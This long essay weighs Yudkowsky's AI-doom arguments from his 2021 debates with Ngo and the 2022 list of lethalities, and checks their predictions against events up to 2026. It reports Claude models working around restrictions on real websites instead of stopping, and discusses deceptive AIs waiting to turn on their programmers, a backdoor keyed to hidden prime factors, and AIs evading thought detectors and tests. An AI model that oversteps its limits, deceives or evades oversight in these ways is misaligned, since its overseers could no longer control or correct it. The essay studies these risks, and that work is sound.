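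At the end of the third conversation, Ngo said that he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views and had not yet changed his mind much, though he expected to move somewhat after thinking them over. He may therefore not have absorbed everything. But if someone can state an argument and say which step he rejects and why, evidence could settle the disagreement. Ngo thought so too, and had asked Yudkowsky what his theory had successfully predicted.

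## Ngo's request for predictions, and how the 2021 statements look now

Even if Yudkowsky could not teach Ngo the concept, he might still have shown him that it works by pointing to predictions made with it in advance. A theory that explains many different things usually leads to discoveries that nobody was looking for. Astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity, for example, to work out where to look for Neptune. Someone who cannot follow the mathematics can still check whether the planet is there, so a record of advance predictions would let outsiders judge a skill they do not have.

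Ngo asked for such a record because of how one of Yudkowsky's earlier arguments had turned out. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had argued that AI could gain abilities very quickly once it was able to improve itself. AI then gained abilities very quickly for the more mundane reason that companies used far more computing power to train it. Ngo suspected that consequentialism might also matter less than Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky replied that he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. A start-up's careful plan for its millionth user may be sound even if the company fails because it cannot hire programmers. Ngo pointed out that a forecast also needs the premise that no other development will make the argument less relevant, and that with this premise included, the argument had been wrong. Yudkowsky accepted this and said he had learned to state such premises explicitly.

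### Predictions that sound like common sense

On 14 September 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether the successes of economics were good evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much better evidence, because natural selection had trained humans to run around the savanna and they went on to reach the moon. Ngo instead wanted a successful prediction that somebody had made using the theory.

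Yudkowsky said this seldom happens, because people usually know the surface facts before anyone finds the deeper theory behind them. His example was evolutionary psychology, which explains the mind as a product of natural selection and predicts that people will enjoy activities connected with reproduction. An imaginary sceptic called Simplicio thinks this means dressing up for dates, which he dislikes. When an evolutionary psychologist explains that she means orgasms, Simplicio says everybody knew that already. Yudkowsky thinks Simplicio has forgotten that, without natural selection, people could just as easily have got their greatest pleasure from rolling down hills.

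He thought the predictions of expected utility were equally easy to overlook. People want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and do what they expect will get them what they want. If someone wants money and a regulation blocks one way of making it, they will look for a way around the regulation.

Yudkowsky is right that a fact can support a theory even if everyone already knew it. The strength of that support depends on how much more likely the fact is if the theory is true than if a rival theory is true. But a person who already knows the facts can choose which ones to count and adjust the theory slightly to fit them. Ngo said that people often misapply evolutionary psychology in this way, and that it is very hard to catch them without asking for predictions in advance. Yudkowsky answered that a theory fits everything only when somebody derives the predictions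 wrongly. Ngo replied that whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly was exactly what they were disputing. This seems to me the strongest argument in the exchange, because the derivation depends on a skill that Ngo had no way to inspect.

Yudkowsky offered one prediction that nobody could yet check. He said that if people train a large neural network until it solves many new kinds of problem, it will tend to value some outcomes more than others, judge some more likely than others, and roughly multiply value by likelihood when it divides its resources between plans. Ngo repeated that he was asking for predictions that had already succeeded.

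A later study fits this statement fairly well. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, and the value they put on a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average value of its prizes. But the models may have picked up these preferences from the human writing they were trained on, and choosing between described outcomes is very different from acting to bring one about. The result is also consistent with Ngo's view.

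### Two examples and a forest

Ngo worried that people who find an elegant theory that fits their data tend to overestimate how much the data support it. He thought falsifiable predictions were about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that people had observed only two general optimizers, natural selection and human beings. In his view, people could either try to reason carefully about those two or claim to be too humble to do so and then rely on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought the shortage of examples made the problem worse. If a theory is supposed to describe intelligent agents in general, somebody should have used it to learn something new about the two that exist. The two examples are also not independent, since natural selection produced human beings.

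Yudkowsky said he would love to have advance predictions, and that he would also like ten billion dollars. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who, instead of repeatedly announcing that he has no map, tries to work out which way is north and then walks with less confidence than a map would give him. If the question had been about thermodynamics, he would have told Ngo without qualification that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Instead, he said only that things looked a certain way and that people should watch for a miracle.

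This is a reasonable policy, but it doesn't specify how much confidence to give up, and Yudkowsky was quite confident about the outcome for someone who could not predict the path to it. Earlier that day, Ngo had asked how likely such a miracle was to save humanity. Yudkowsky put the chance at less than 10 per cent, largely because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of one.

Yudkowsky also accused Ngo of applying the standard selectively. Ngo had asked him for his biggest disagreement with an essay by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to progress fairly gradually. Yudkowsky wondered whether Ngo had asked what detailed predictions the theories in that essay had made. Ngo did not answer before the session ended. The complaint was fair, but Ngo could have replied that he was much less sure of his conclusions than Yudkowsky was, and that people who spread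 their probability widely need less evidence than people who concentrate it.

### Neptune, calculus and George Soros

Yudkowsky asked whether probability was a deep theory too, and what it had ever predicted. Ngo suggested the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent random quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then take credit for every useful algorithm based on expected utility, though he thought that would be too easy. A reader later offered Ngo a similar example, reinforcement learning, which trains a system to get as much reward as it can on average. Ngo found such examples helpful but said he would need to think much more about how far they supported Yudkowsky's use of the theory.

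The argument continued in the comments after MIRI published the log, and Bensinger later quoted part of it at the start of another log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Yudkowsky said that Ngo was confusing two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and the discovery of Neptune supports it. Probability theory is more like calculus, a tool for organising what one knows. People would have asked Newton how he knew that the planets moved as his equations required, rather than asking him to prove that calculus was powerful by producing some marvellous object with it. Yudkowsky said Ngo should likewise have asked how anyone knows that a real AI will end up close to the abstraction.

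That is a better question than whether expected utility is a powerful theory. But it is an empirical question, so answering it requires ordinary evidence, which the comparison with calculus does not provide.

Ngo thought the first question was whether the abstraction made sense. He gave the example of the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which is roughly that investors' beliefs about a market change the market, which in turn changes their beliefs. If Soros says that some event is a prediction of reflexivity, an outsider can't tell whether it follows from the theory or is merely consistent with it. Ngo said he was in the same position when Yudkowsky told him that something followed from consequentialism. Consequentialism might be a crisp abstraction or an evocative metaphor. In another comment, he gave an exaggerated example in which somebody claims that fluid dynamics explains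 the economy, since money flows and economies can be turbulent. The theory's exactness about fluids would not make it exact when applied to money.

The best remedy would have been for Yudkowsky to explain the whole abstraction. Ngo asked for advance predictions as a backup, because he did not think Soros could produce impressive ones. He compared the request to asking people to bet, which helps show whether they expected something or are making up a story afterwards.

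Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions, but said he was talking about what other people should believe if they had no time to absorb them. Yudkowsky may therefore be entitled to a belief that he cannot yet ask others to share.

One reader, who said he relied heavily on the same kind of thinking as Yudkowsky, supplied a prediction of the sort Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often turn a substance A into B and B back into A. Suppose the first reaction uses up some energy E, and the second recovers none. If every substance has a value *v* to the cell, and the cell runs only reactions that do not lose value, it can run both reactions only if

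v(A) + v(E) ≤ v(B) and v(B) ≤ v(A)

which is impossible unless energy is worth nothing. So the cell should shut down one of them. That much is obvious, but the same rule should hold across a whole network of reactions, where it is not obvious at all. If biologists found an exception, the reader expected them to discover that the cell was getting some unnoticed benefit from it. If they looked and found no benefit, he would count that heavily against the theory.

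Ngo thanked him and said that gathering more such examples was one of the most promising ways to bridge the gap. The exchange shows that someone who shares Yudkowsky's way of thinking can state a test that a stranger could carry out. But this test would only show whether evolution makes cells economical, and Ngo's doubts were about AI.

### Knowledge of what cannot work

Adam Shimi (2021), in *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*, offered an explanation for why Yudkowsky had so few predictions to show. Shimi, an alignment researcher, had shared Ngo's frustration and went back through years of Yudkowsky's writing to build the strongest version of his position. He concluded that what Yudkowsky calls deep knowledge is mainly useful for identifying what cannot work. An engineer can use thermodynamics to rule out every design for a perpetual motion machine, but not to decide which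 engine to build.

An example from 2008 shows how this is supposed to work. *Moore's law* is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Some futurists extended the trend past the arrival of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky objected that the trend depends on human engineers who think at human speed, so there is no reason to expect it to continue once machines do the engineering. He could say that progress should speed up at that point, though not by how much, while someone who knew only the trend could not tell when it was about to break.

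Shimi thinks knowledge of this kind is trustworthy because it is compressed. A few simple principles let a person rederive most of what people already know and rule out many untested ideas. Yudkowsky's favourite example is Einstein, who in his telling found general relativity by reasoning from what the laws of physics tend to look like. A reader of Shimi's post pointed to a correction by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Einstein had spent more than a year on a mistaken approach, and he abandoned it partly because his calculations did not fit the orbit of Mercury. Shimi answered that Einstein must still have discarded a vast number of possible theories before a few figures could settle the matter. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that even excellent intuition needs correction from evidence such as Mercury's orbit.

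Another reader complained that the debates amounted to Yudkowsky saying "Trust me", since he said that others had not done the homework and that he could not tell them what it was. Shimi thought people could check Yudkowsky's principles by finding out which successful theories they are meant to compress, seeing whether those theories can be derived from them, and then seeing whether the principles rule out much when applied to other problems. He admitted this would be a lot of work.

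Shimi's account explains something Yudkowsky said in a later conversation. When he and Ngo discussed GPT-3, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions, between about 2008 and 2015, of what AI would be able to do before *AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Yudkowsky could not think of any in particular, and said that his view of the future was not supposed to let him predict such things, except in rare flashes.

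But saying that something cannot happen is also a prediction, and often a bold one. If Shimi is right, Ngo should have asked for a list of things that will not happen. The analogy with thermodynamics fits the logs poorly, because in the first conversation Yudkowsky had told Ngo that "there is very very little which my model of intelligence rules out". He thought people would die because they could not get certain dangerous things right on the first try, before easier and deadlier methods spread. That is a claim about what people will manage in a limited time, and no law of nature rules out their success.

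### What consequentialism would need

Physicists can reject a perpetual motion machine without examining it because they agree on what energy is and how to measure it, and because they have tested its conservation in an enormous range of systems. They also know exactly where each law applies. In the comments on the log, one reader wrote that no engine can be more efficient than a Carnot engine, an ideal engine that sets an upper limit. Another corrected him, since the limit holds only for *heat* engines. A heat engine working between 500 and 300 kelvin can turn at most

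1 − 300/500 = 0.4

or 40 per cent of its heat into work. An inventor with a fuel cell that is 50 per cent efficient has broken no law, because a fuel cell is not a heat engine.

For consequentialism to rule out a plan for safe AI in this way, people who disagree about the danger would need a way to measure how consequentialist a system is and get the same answer. The imaginary blender suggests what such a measure might look like, but the reader who proposed the test on bacteria knew of no good mathematical formulation of what Yudkowsky meant. They would also need evidence that any trained system able to do the work in question must score highly. Otherwise a proposed safe AI might be the equivalent of a fuel cell, able to do the work without a high score.

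Even then, somebody would have to show that a high score leads to disaster. Shah strongly agreed with Yudkowsky that consequentialist reasoning is a major source of danger and that plans with a very large impact require it. But he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, because he thought that partial safeguards might hold for long enough, that such reasoning might end up aimed at a tolerable goal without much effort, and that people would coordinate to avoid the greatest risks. His example is also evidence against the idea that anyone who grasps the concept will become a pessimist.

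### Self-driving cars

Five years later, the statement in the logs that looks worst is Yudkowsky's remark on 14 September that he expected AGI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars. Waymo now sells rides in driverless cars in several American cities.

Yudkowsky had softened the remark by November 2021. In a note added to the log, he called it incautious and said he should have offered it as a very tentative guess, or said only that he would not be surprised. He had been more careful in the first conversation, where he gave more than half his probability to scenarios where AI becomes able to destroy the world before regulators let anyone sell self-driving cars on the mass market. He also described a scenario where limited AI learns to drive well before AGI becomes dangerous, which is much closer to what happened. The incautious remark was also vague, because a taxi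 service is not quite a mass market in cars, and Waymo had already opened a small driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020.

How much the outcome counts against him depends on which version of his forecast is used. Suppose his view gave a 55 per cent chance that AGI would kill everyone first, and a rival view gave 1 per cent. Humanity was then 2.2 times (0.99/0.45) as likely to survive until the taxis arrived on the rival view, and an observer who began at even odds should now give that view a probability of about 69 per cent. If "would not be surprised" means 20 per cent, the ratio is only 1.24 and the probability is about 55 per cent. The forecast could only lose him credit, because nobody would have been alive to see it come true.

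He leaned towards the wrong order of events, but his forecast rested on guesses about timing and regulators. The taxis are therefore very little evidence about whether a very capable AI would be a consequentialist.

### Scaling

In the first conversation, Yudkowsky suspected that "Stack More Layers alone", his name for making neural networks bigger and changing little else, would not lead to true AGI. He later said, more precisely, that the success of GPT-3 had not convinced him that a similar model would match human performance if it had 300 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. But he said GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of it.

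Outsiders cannot test this claim, because the leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their best models. Those models also rely on more than scaling. Developers first train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make them better at solving problems. A pessimist can say that reinforcement learning is what Yudkowsky thought was missing. A critic of his view can answer that the technique was already old in 2021, and that scaling plus known methods took AI much further than he had suggested.

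Yudkowsky did better on a related point. Ngo had observed that it was hard to improve a trained neural network's performance by giving it more computing power while it was running. Yudkowsky replied that people would probably invent better versions without this limitation before AGI became practical. Since 2024, companies have sold models that reason at length before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning a model does. Yudkowsky's prediction was hedged but specific, and it came true. However, it was about what AI would be able to do, and someone could have made it without holding any view about the danger.

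### Mathematics and the abilities that come with it

Ngo's clearest expectation was that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals in the world. Yudkowsky expected such abilities to come with others, but he made a partial exception for theorem proving and added that he might be wrong.

In the comments on Ngo's 2021 essay, Yudkowsky said he was fine with the idea of a proof made with AI settling the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI had posted the manuscripts on 6 October. They were written by an unreleased model and contained solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI withdrew the three over a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had been given about 4,000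 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis.

Ngo can point out that AI has produced a great deal of new mathematics and that nobody has reported it pursuing a goal of its own while doing so. Yudkowsky can reply that he allowed for this, and that the leading models that do mathematics also write software and operate computers. But companies train their models to do those other things too, because customers will pay for them, so finding both abilities in one model does not show that either produced the other.

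A fairer test would start with a system trained only on mathematics. Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars implies that a few changes should make such a system good at getting things done in the world. If it needed nearly as much further training as one with no mathematical training, Ngo's view would be considerably better supported. OpenAI's manuscripts don't include this comparison.

Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, also from October 2026, bears more directly on Yudkowsky's concern. Anthropic found that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

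This resembles Yudkowsky's example of the person who wants money and looks for a way round a regulation, which he had offered as a dull prediction about people. Pessimists can reasonably count the AI's behaviour in their favour, since it appeared without the developers asking for it. Ngo's side can reply that Claude seems to have been trying to finish tasks that people had given it. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce such persistence without giving a model any larger aim. Ngo had also argued only that less goal-directed systems were possible, not that companies would choose to build them.

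The report is therefore some evidence that training an AI to complete difficult tasks also makes it get around obstacles. The report is a collection of incidents, so it can't show how often this happens across all of Claude's work. It also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues an assigned task too hard from one that would resist its developers to pursue its own goal, which is the difference that matters most to the dispute.

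### How long the middle period lasts

Ngo placed much of his hope in a middle period, when AI would be very useful but not yet able to take over, and people could learn from it. Soares suggested that Yudkowsky was confident humanity would not pass through such a period slowly. Yudkowsky did not claim that much confidence, and said that if humanity did pass through one slowly, he would have no right to complain that reality had broken the rules. But he said he would be very pleasantly surprised if people spent five years with systems that could dramatically increase world output and actually used them for that.

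Something like the middle period seems to have begun by late 2026. More than a billion people use AI, and it does original mathematics. Shah had expected AI's shallow tricks to become deeper gradually, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Progress so far looks more like what Shah described, though a pessimist can answer that the sharp change is still to come.

Two of Yudkowsky's other guesses make it harder to postpone judgement indefinitely. In the later conversation, he suspected that training without much general intelligence would not produce even a scientist as good as a "village idiot", which Ngo called a strong prediction. If today's systems lack general intelligence, their mathematical ability is strong evidence against that prediction. If they do have it, they have probably entered what Yudkowsky called the "weirdly ~human AGI" phase. He expected this phase to last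 less than five years before somebody could destroy the world by running the same kind of AI on more computers. People will disagree about when the phase began, but for any reasonable start date the five years will be over by the early 2030s.

He also predicted that no AI could make two strawberries that are identical down to the level of their cells, and put them on a plate, without the world ending. He would be wrong if an AI did this and people survived, but no AI has done it yet.

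## The 2022 list of lethalities and the test of writing it unprompted

Yudkowsky's forecasts do not show whether he has the skill he claims, but anyone can read his reasons, which he published in June 2022 as the 43 numbered points of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Near the end, he wrote that reading the list would not give anyone the ability he had used to write it.

The first nine points explain why Yudkowsky thinks people must solve alignment on the first attempt that matters. The next 27 describe technical difficulties, and the last seven are about the people working on them. He would count an AI as a success if it did something large enough to save the world with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. Most of the technical points are short arguments that need no special talent to follow. In point 27, for example, he expects that training an AI to avoid thoughts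 that a detector marks as dangerous will produce fewer dangerous thoughts, but also some that the detector misses.

### An ability he does not know how to train

In point 39, Yudkowsky writes that he worked all this out "using the null string as input". A null string is empty text, so he means that nobody had to argue him into it. He has little hope of good alignment research from people who waited for somebody else's argument. He calls the ability to notice deadly problems unprompted "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" that he does not know how to train into others, and he suspects it is related to the security mindset.

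In point 40, Yudkowsky discusses hiring people with brilliant records. They often come from fields where they quickly find out whether they were right, and he doubts that they would do as well without such feedback. He thinks paying them $5 million each would achieve little, because neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad unless he supervised them closely, which he does not have the stamina to do. He has slightly more hope for large prizes awarded after the work is done, though a judge would still have to recognise good work.

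In point 41, the list's author writes that a peer of his needs "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch". He had put off writing the list for about five years and nobody else wrote it in that time, so he concludes that humanity still has only one person who can. He allows that somebody may have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up, though he is not hopeful.

In point 42 he adds that nobody has a plan for survival. He says every candidate fails because of "giant visible gaping holes" that he sees immediately.

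Yudkowsky claims that most readers cannot extend the list by finding the next deadly problem without help. This is different from claiming that they cannot judge whether its 43 points are true. He contrasts writing the list with nodding along to it, and he offers the points as corrections of particular mistakes, which would be useless if readers could not recognise a correction. One sentence does suggest that they cannot judge the list either. He is sure that some of his analysis is wrong, and he says that noticing and fixing the flaws takes the same ability as writing the list. But he is talking there about "new basic work", and a reader can reject a bad argument without being able to replace it.

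The defence from tacit understanding requires that readers' doubts count for little, which would follow if readers could not judge the list. Readers who merely cannot extend it may make poor researchers, but their objections to it still deserve an answer, because people can find faults in work they could not have produced, as when someone who could never compose a chess problem notices that it has two solutions.

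### Different readers, different answers

Yudkowsky gives another reason for the list's lack of order. He had tried and failed several times to write a well-organised account, because readers have different ideas about why humanity would survive and want different points addressed first. Some get loudly upset when he starts elsewhere. He eventually settled for what he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants".

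Yudkowsky had said something similar in November 2021, when Shah was summarising the conversations with Ngo for a newsletter and referred to Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky objected that he had customised his answers for Ngo. In the emails published in the log of Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah accepted this but asked what part the argument played in Yudkowsky's thinking. Shah suggested that it might be one of several nearly independent arguments, so that removing it would hardly matter. It might instead be the main argument with some emphases meant for Ngo, in which case refuting it would matter a great deal, or perhaps Yudkowsky seldom thought about it and it had just come up. Shah's question was a good one, because a critic needs to know how much depends on an argument to judge whether it is worth refuting.

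Anyone who answers questions from the public has Yudkowsky's difficulty, whether or not they have a skill they cannot put into words. An index of common objections, with a reply to each, is one ordinary remedy. The difficulty also does not prevent people from breaking the argument into premises, since they can state the same premises in any order.

In *On AGI Ruin* (2022), Zvi Mowshowitz wished that Yudkowsky had shown which points depend on which, and partly did this himself by condensing the list into nine claims and the conclusion "DOOM". He agreed fully with five of the claims and mostly with three. He most doubted the claim that five more groups will be able to build a world-destroying AI within two years of the first group, because he thought some hard step or secret technique might give one group a much longer lead.

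Mowshowitz does not work in AI safety and says he lacks technical knowledge, but he could still judge the list claim by claim. One of his nine claims, that most attempts at safety research end up making AI more capable, is not in the list, but he thought it followed from the rest.

### Who had said it before

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thought it "ridiculously unfair" to complain that nobody else had written the list, because there are so many relevant thoughts that no two people would choose the same ones. He was confident that he, Christiano, Ngo or Scott Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea in it. He matched 34 of the first 36 points with earlier work and dismissed the other two as replies to particular bad plans.

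Hubinger then checked three of his matches, chosen at random, and a reader examined the same three. Point 14 is that an AI may first get a real chance to overthrow its programmers only when it is already fully dangerous. Hubinger quoted *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which he had co-written, on how a deceptive AI might watch for good opportunities to turn on its programmers, and the reader accepted this match. Point 15 is that a fast gain in ability may break many safeguards at once, and the reader noted that Ngo's earlier passage dealt only with the fast gain. The reader firmly rejected the match for Yudkowsky's point 32, that an AI cannot imitate human writing very well without powerful thinking of its own, because Hubinger had quoted a passage about something else. Even if a third of all his matches were wrong, more than 20 of the points would have earlier sources.

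Another reader thought Hubinger had missed the real complaint, which was that nobody else seemed to be discovering new points. As this reader remembered it, earlier ideas had prompted Hubinger's paper, so it did not count as writing from scratch. But the reader also doubted that Yudkowsky had started from nothing, given what he had written about his own youth. Yudkowsky conceded that the string he started from was only "nearly empty". Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler, Vernor Vinge and others had told him that the subject was important, though they had not argued him out of anything.

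If Yudkowsky is allowed that much help, other people should be allowed some too. But most of them entered the field after him and learned from him or from people who had read him. He joked that much of the field was "myself wearing various trenchcoats". They have also been able to read the list since June 2022, so nobody can now prove that they would have written it unprompted. The test therefore identifies the first person to write the list, who may not have been the only person able to write it.

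A fairer test would be whether other people can add to the list. Yudkowsky invited Hubinger to name difficulties he had left out, and Hubinger named five off the top of his head. One is that developers can never rule out deception by searching for inputs that make an AI misbehave, because some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Suppose a deceptive AI behaves well until somebody shows it the two prime factors of a particular very large number. The AI can check the factors by multiplying them, but developers can't include them in a test if they can't find them.

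Another of the five relies on Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given kind of behaviour, even with full access to its code. Hubinger added that developers might still be able to check for some internal feature that guarantees the behaviour they want.

Yudkowsky urged Hubinger to write up these difficulties and keep going for as long as he could, but said that he himself had been trying to list more central ones. Another reader pointed out that people disagree about which difficulties are central, which makes the test harder to apply. If Yudkowsky decides which are central, nobody can pass without his approval. Hubinger had at least shown that he could add difficulties to the list when asked.

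Christiano replied with his own list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which begins with the agreements. He thinks that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that catastrophically risky systems could exist soon without a strong consensus about the danger, and that the world might respond unproductively even with such a consensus. Since he believes all this, his disagreements are hard to attribute to a failure to see the problem.

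### Why nobody else had written the list

One reader reported that the list added little to what they already knew. This reader may have learned its points from Yudkowsky's earlier work and been unable to discover them independently. But if other researchers already knew most of these points, ignorance does not explain why none of them had published such a list.

Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky was too quick to dismiss writing ability as a reason nobody else had written the list. He argued that few people in the field write as well as Yudkowsky or have had nearly as much practice. Readers would also have been less forgiving of such contempt from anybody else. A more modest author would have tried to improve the list, which would have made it longer and delayed it. Even Yudkowsky, who had the knowledge and thought the list important, took years to publish a version he considered poor.

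Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Yudkowsky has three peers and that he has none. If each peer had a 70 per cent chance of publishing such a list by 2022, the chance that all three stayed silent was 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, and the observer should become nearly certain that there are no peers. If each had only a 10 per cent chance, all three would have stayed silent with probability

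0.9³ = 0.729

and the observer's probability that the peers exist should fall only from 50 to 42 per cent.

Some people had stayed silent on purpose. One had avoided discussing *pivotal acts*, Yudkowsky's term for large actions that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. This person feared giving bad people ideas and assumed better mathematicians were already considering the matter in private. Another said they had privately written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky when *AGI Ruin* appeared. When Yudkowsky asked why it had been private, someone answered that Yudkowsky had a blind spot about the effect of his own standing in the community.

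Researchers may also leave a problem alone because they do not expect it to arise. Yudkowsky had complained in an earlier discussion that nobody else was describing how an AI might get past tests meant to catch it plotting. A reader replied that most researchers expect to find methods of making AI accept correction that will keep working as it becomes more capable, so they spend little time on what happens if those methods have already failed. The reader thought they would have given basically Yudkowsky's answer if he had asked them to assume the failure, and regretted that he had answered the question before anyone else could try. Asking them a new question of this kind would be an easy test. If the reader is right, the other researchers have the skill, though their forecast may be wrong.

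### Whether examples can teach it

Mowshowitz also doubted that the ability is so hard to train. He said that he once had no security mindset and now has some, and that Yudkowsky taught him much of it through examples over the years. He suspected that few people had seriously tried to teach it, and suggested asking those who work in security. Although he is judging his own progress and does not claim to have caught up with Yudkowsky, his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can convey the skill.

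A reader of his post recalled learning the same thing as an intern. The teachers would present an encryption method with a persuasive explanation of why it was hard to break, then break it by attacking an assumption in the explanation, such as who had access to the hardware. The interns then had to break things themselves. The reader guessed that nobody had failed, but interns came by referral, so the organisation had probably chosen people who were likely to learn the skill.

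### Holes in a plan

Outsiders can check Yudkowsky's claim about other people's plans more easily than his other three claims, because someone who sees a hole in a plan can point to it. For example, in his conversation with Shah on 6 November 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that optimistic plans seem workable because they are vague. He suspected that an optimist imagines an AI designing tiny machines when asked how powerful it will be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it will be. He therefore wanted to hear concretely how a safe, narrow AI could help with alignment research.

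Shah suggested AI assistants that label the parts of a neural network by what they represent, in terms people can understand, or that search for inputs on which another AI would behave badly. Yudkowsky replied that better ways of looking inside an AI would give people stronger evidence that it was planning to kill them, but no way to make it stop. Shah pointed out that developers could change the AI by training it on the inputs these assistants found.

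They then discussed training an AI on safe tasks, such as answering messages, with people rating the answers. Yudkowsky objected that an AI powerful enough to save the world would face situations unlike any in its training. Shah used Yudkowsky's own comparison against him, saying nobody would accept that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky agreed that training can carry over to new situations, but he expected the AI to keep its ability to achieve goals and lose its willingness to accept correction.

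Shah said he was not clear why Yudkowsky expected this so strongly. Shah had said that he saw no great reason for the method to go right or wrong, and had not called it safe. Yudkowsky had found a weak point at once and described it clearly enough for Shah to follow and answer. But whether the weak point is fatal depends on how training generalises, and someone can spot weak points quickly without knowing that.

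Mowshowitz added that Yudkowsky could find holes in almost anybody's plan for almost anything. People usually muddle through, and Mowshowitz did not think a surviving world would necessarily have had a sound written plan decades in advance. He admitted that muddling through offers little comfort when the first failure kills everyone.

### Bensinger's ten reasons

Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023) tried to give a shorter statement than Yudkowsky's, with less about specific technical problems. Its ten reasons include that AI able to do science in general will probably soon far outperform people at it, and that complicated new software usually goes wrong in ways its makers did not foresee. On the latter point, Bensinger called Yudkowsky's dialogues about Amber and Coral in many ways the foundational discussion of the danger, although their main text never mentions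 AI that can do science in general.

Bensinger also wrote that the core of the case is not especially complicated, and he summarised it in a tweet: AI is likely to vastly exceed human scientific ability, people are not on track to know how to aim it, and AIs with unintended goals tend to seek control of all resources. Someone who thinks the core is that simple cannot also think that the case is impossible to put into words. But he did not expect a quick overview to make other people as confident as he was unless they had read more, including work by optimists. He said he was summarising his own reasons and had not tried to make the most persuasive case.

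His claims about plans caused much of the trouble. He wrote that the danger comes from plans themselves, not from anything murky about "agents". He thought instrumental convergence holds for plans, so carrying out a random plan that would achieve something extremely difficult would very probably kill everyone. He expected current methods to produce something closer to a random plan than to the plans of brilliant humans.

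Beneath the post, Bensinger copied two replies to an earlier version on Twitter. Ngo called the earlier version "a terrible framing" for the basics, because agents that try to achieve goals were what worried him. He had once tried to teach beginners all the nuances of his own view and failed badly, and he advised Bensinger to get feedback from his intended readers. Quintin Pope, a critic of the pessimists, denied that training picks at random among all the networks that perform well.

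The comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* were just as specific, and the readers who wrote them could evidently judge its reasons. One found it clearer than most accounts but could not see why most of the simple plans that succeed would be deadly. Another thought the other reasons all depended on the first, because if AI improved slowly, people could fix problems as they appeared. A third proposed a better version of the claim about random plans, arguing that human plans reflect human biology and culture, which neural networks lack, so a network's plans should differ from ours far more than two people's plans differ from each other.

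A few weeks later, Bensinger included goals again in the five premises he wrote for Chalmers. He explained in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that he imagined Chalmers's audience as quite different from his own. This fits Yudkowsky's complaint that no single presentation suits everyone.

Bensinger had ended the earlier post with an exchange in which Aryeh Englander asked Yudkowsky how he could be so sure. Englander thought he understood the main arguments. But Hanson, Christiano and Shah understood the problem differently and mostly saw less risk, and giving their views some weight should lower the estimate. For example, suppose Yudkowsky's view implies a 99 per cent chance of doom and the others imply 20 per cent on average. Someone who gives his view a 70 per cent chance of being right should arrive at

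0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.753

or about 75 per cent.

Yudkowsky answered that a hopeless problem always attracts optimists with "less clear sight", so if he let them change his mind, he would never notice that things were hopeless. Recruiting more people who believe in a badly designed flying machine cannot make it fly. A reader who later reread the exchange still found Englander's position reasonable and did not think Yudkowsky had answered him.

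Yudkowsky is right that the existence of optimists is no evidence against his view if there would be optimists whether or not he was correct. But Englander had named people who had studied the problem and disagreed with Yudkowsky, and one would expect fewer such people if Yudkowsky's arguments were sound. To disregard them, he needs a good reason to think they see the problem less clearly than he does, and their not having written his list first is a poor one.

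## Pope's objection that training an AI is not a security problem

Yudkowsky could be unusually good at seeing how secure systems fail and still be wrong about AI, if training an AI is not a security problem. Quintin Pope argued this in *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a long reply to a podcast interview. Pope works on alignment and put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent.

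As Pope understands it, the security mindset assumes that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to which alignment research will work and how hard it will be. He sees no reason to believe this. Most fields are unlike computer security, and he thinks that if the mindset were useful more widely, more people would have practised it and fewer would find it strange. He also thinks machine learning is too odd for intuitions from other fields to be a good guide. Engineers can often swap one part of a neural network for another and the network will work about as well, but they can't safely do this with a rocket.

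That last point is weaker than it looks. Networks tolerate a lot of random damage, but they can still fail on inputs that somebody has searched for. For example, people can fool an image classifier with deliberately chosen changes that are too small to see. Coral's calculation about the program with 10^2400 possible inputs was about this difference between random inputs and searched-for ones.

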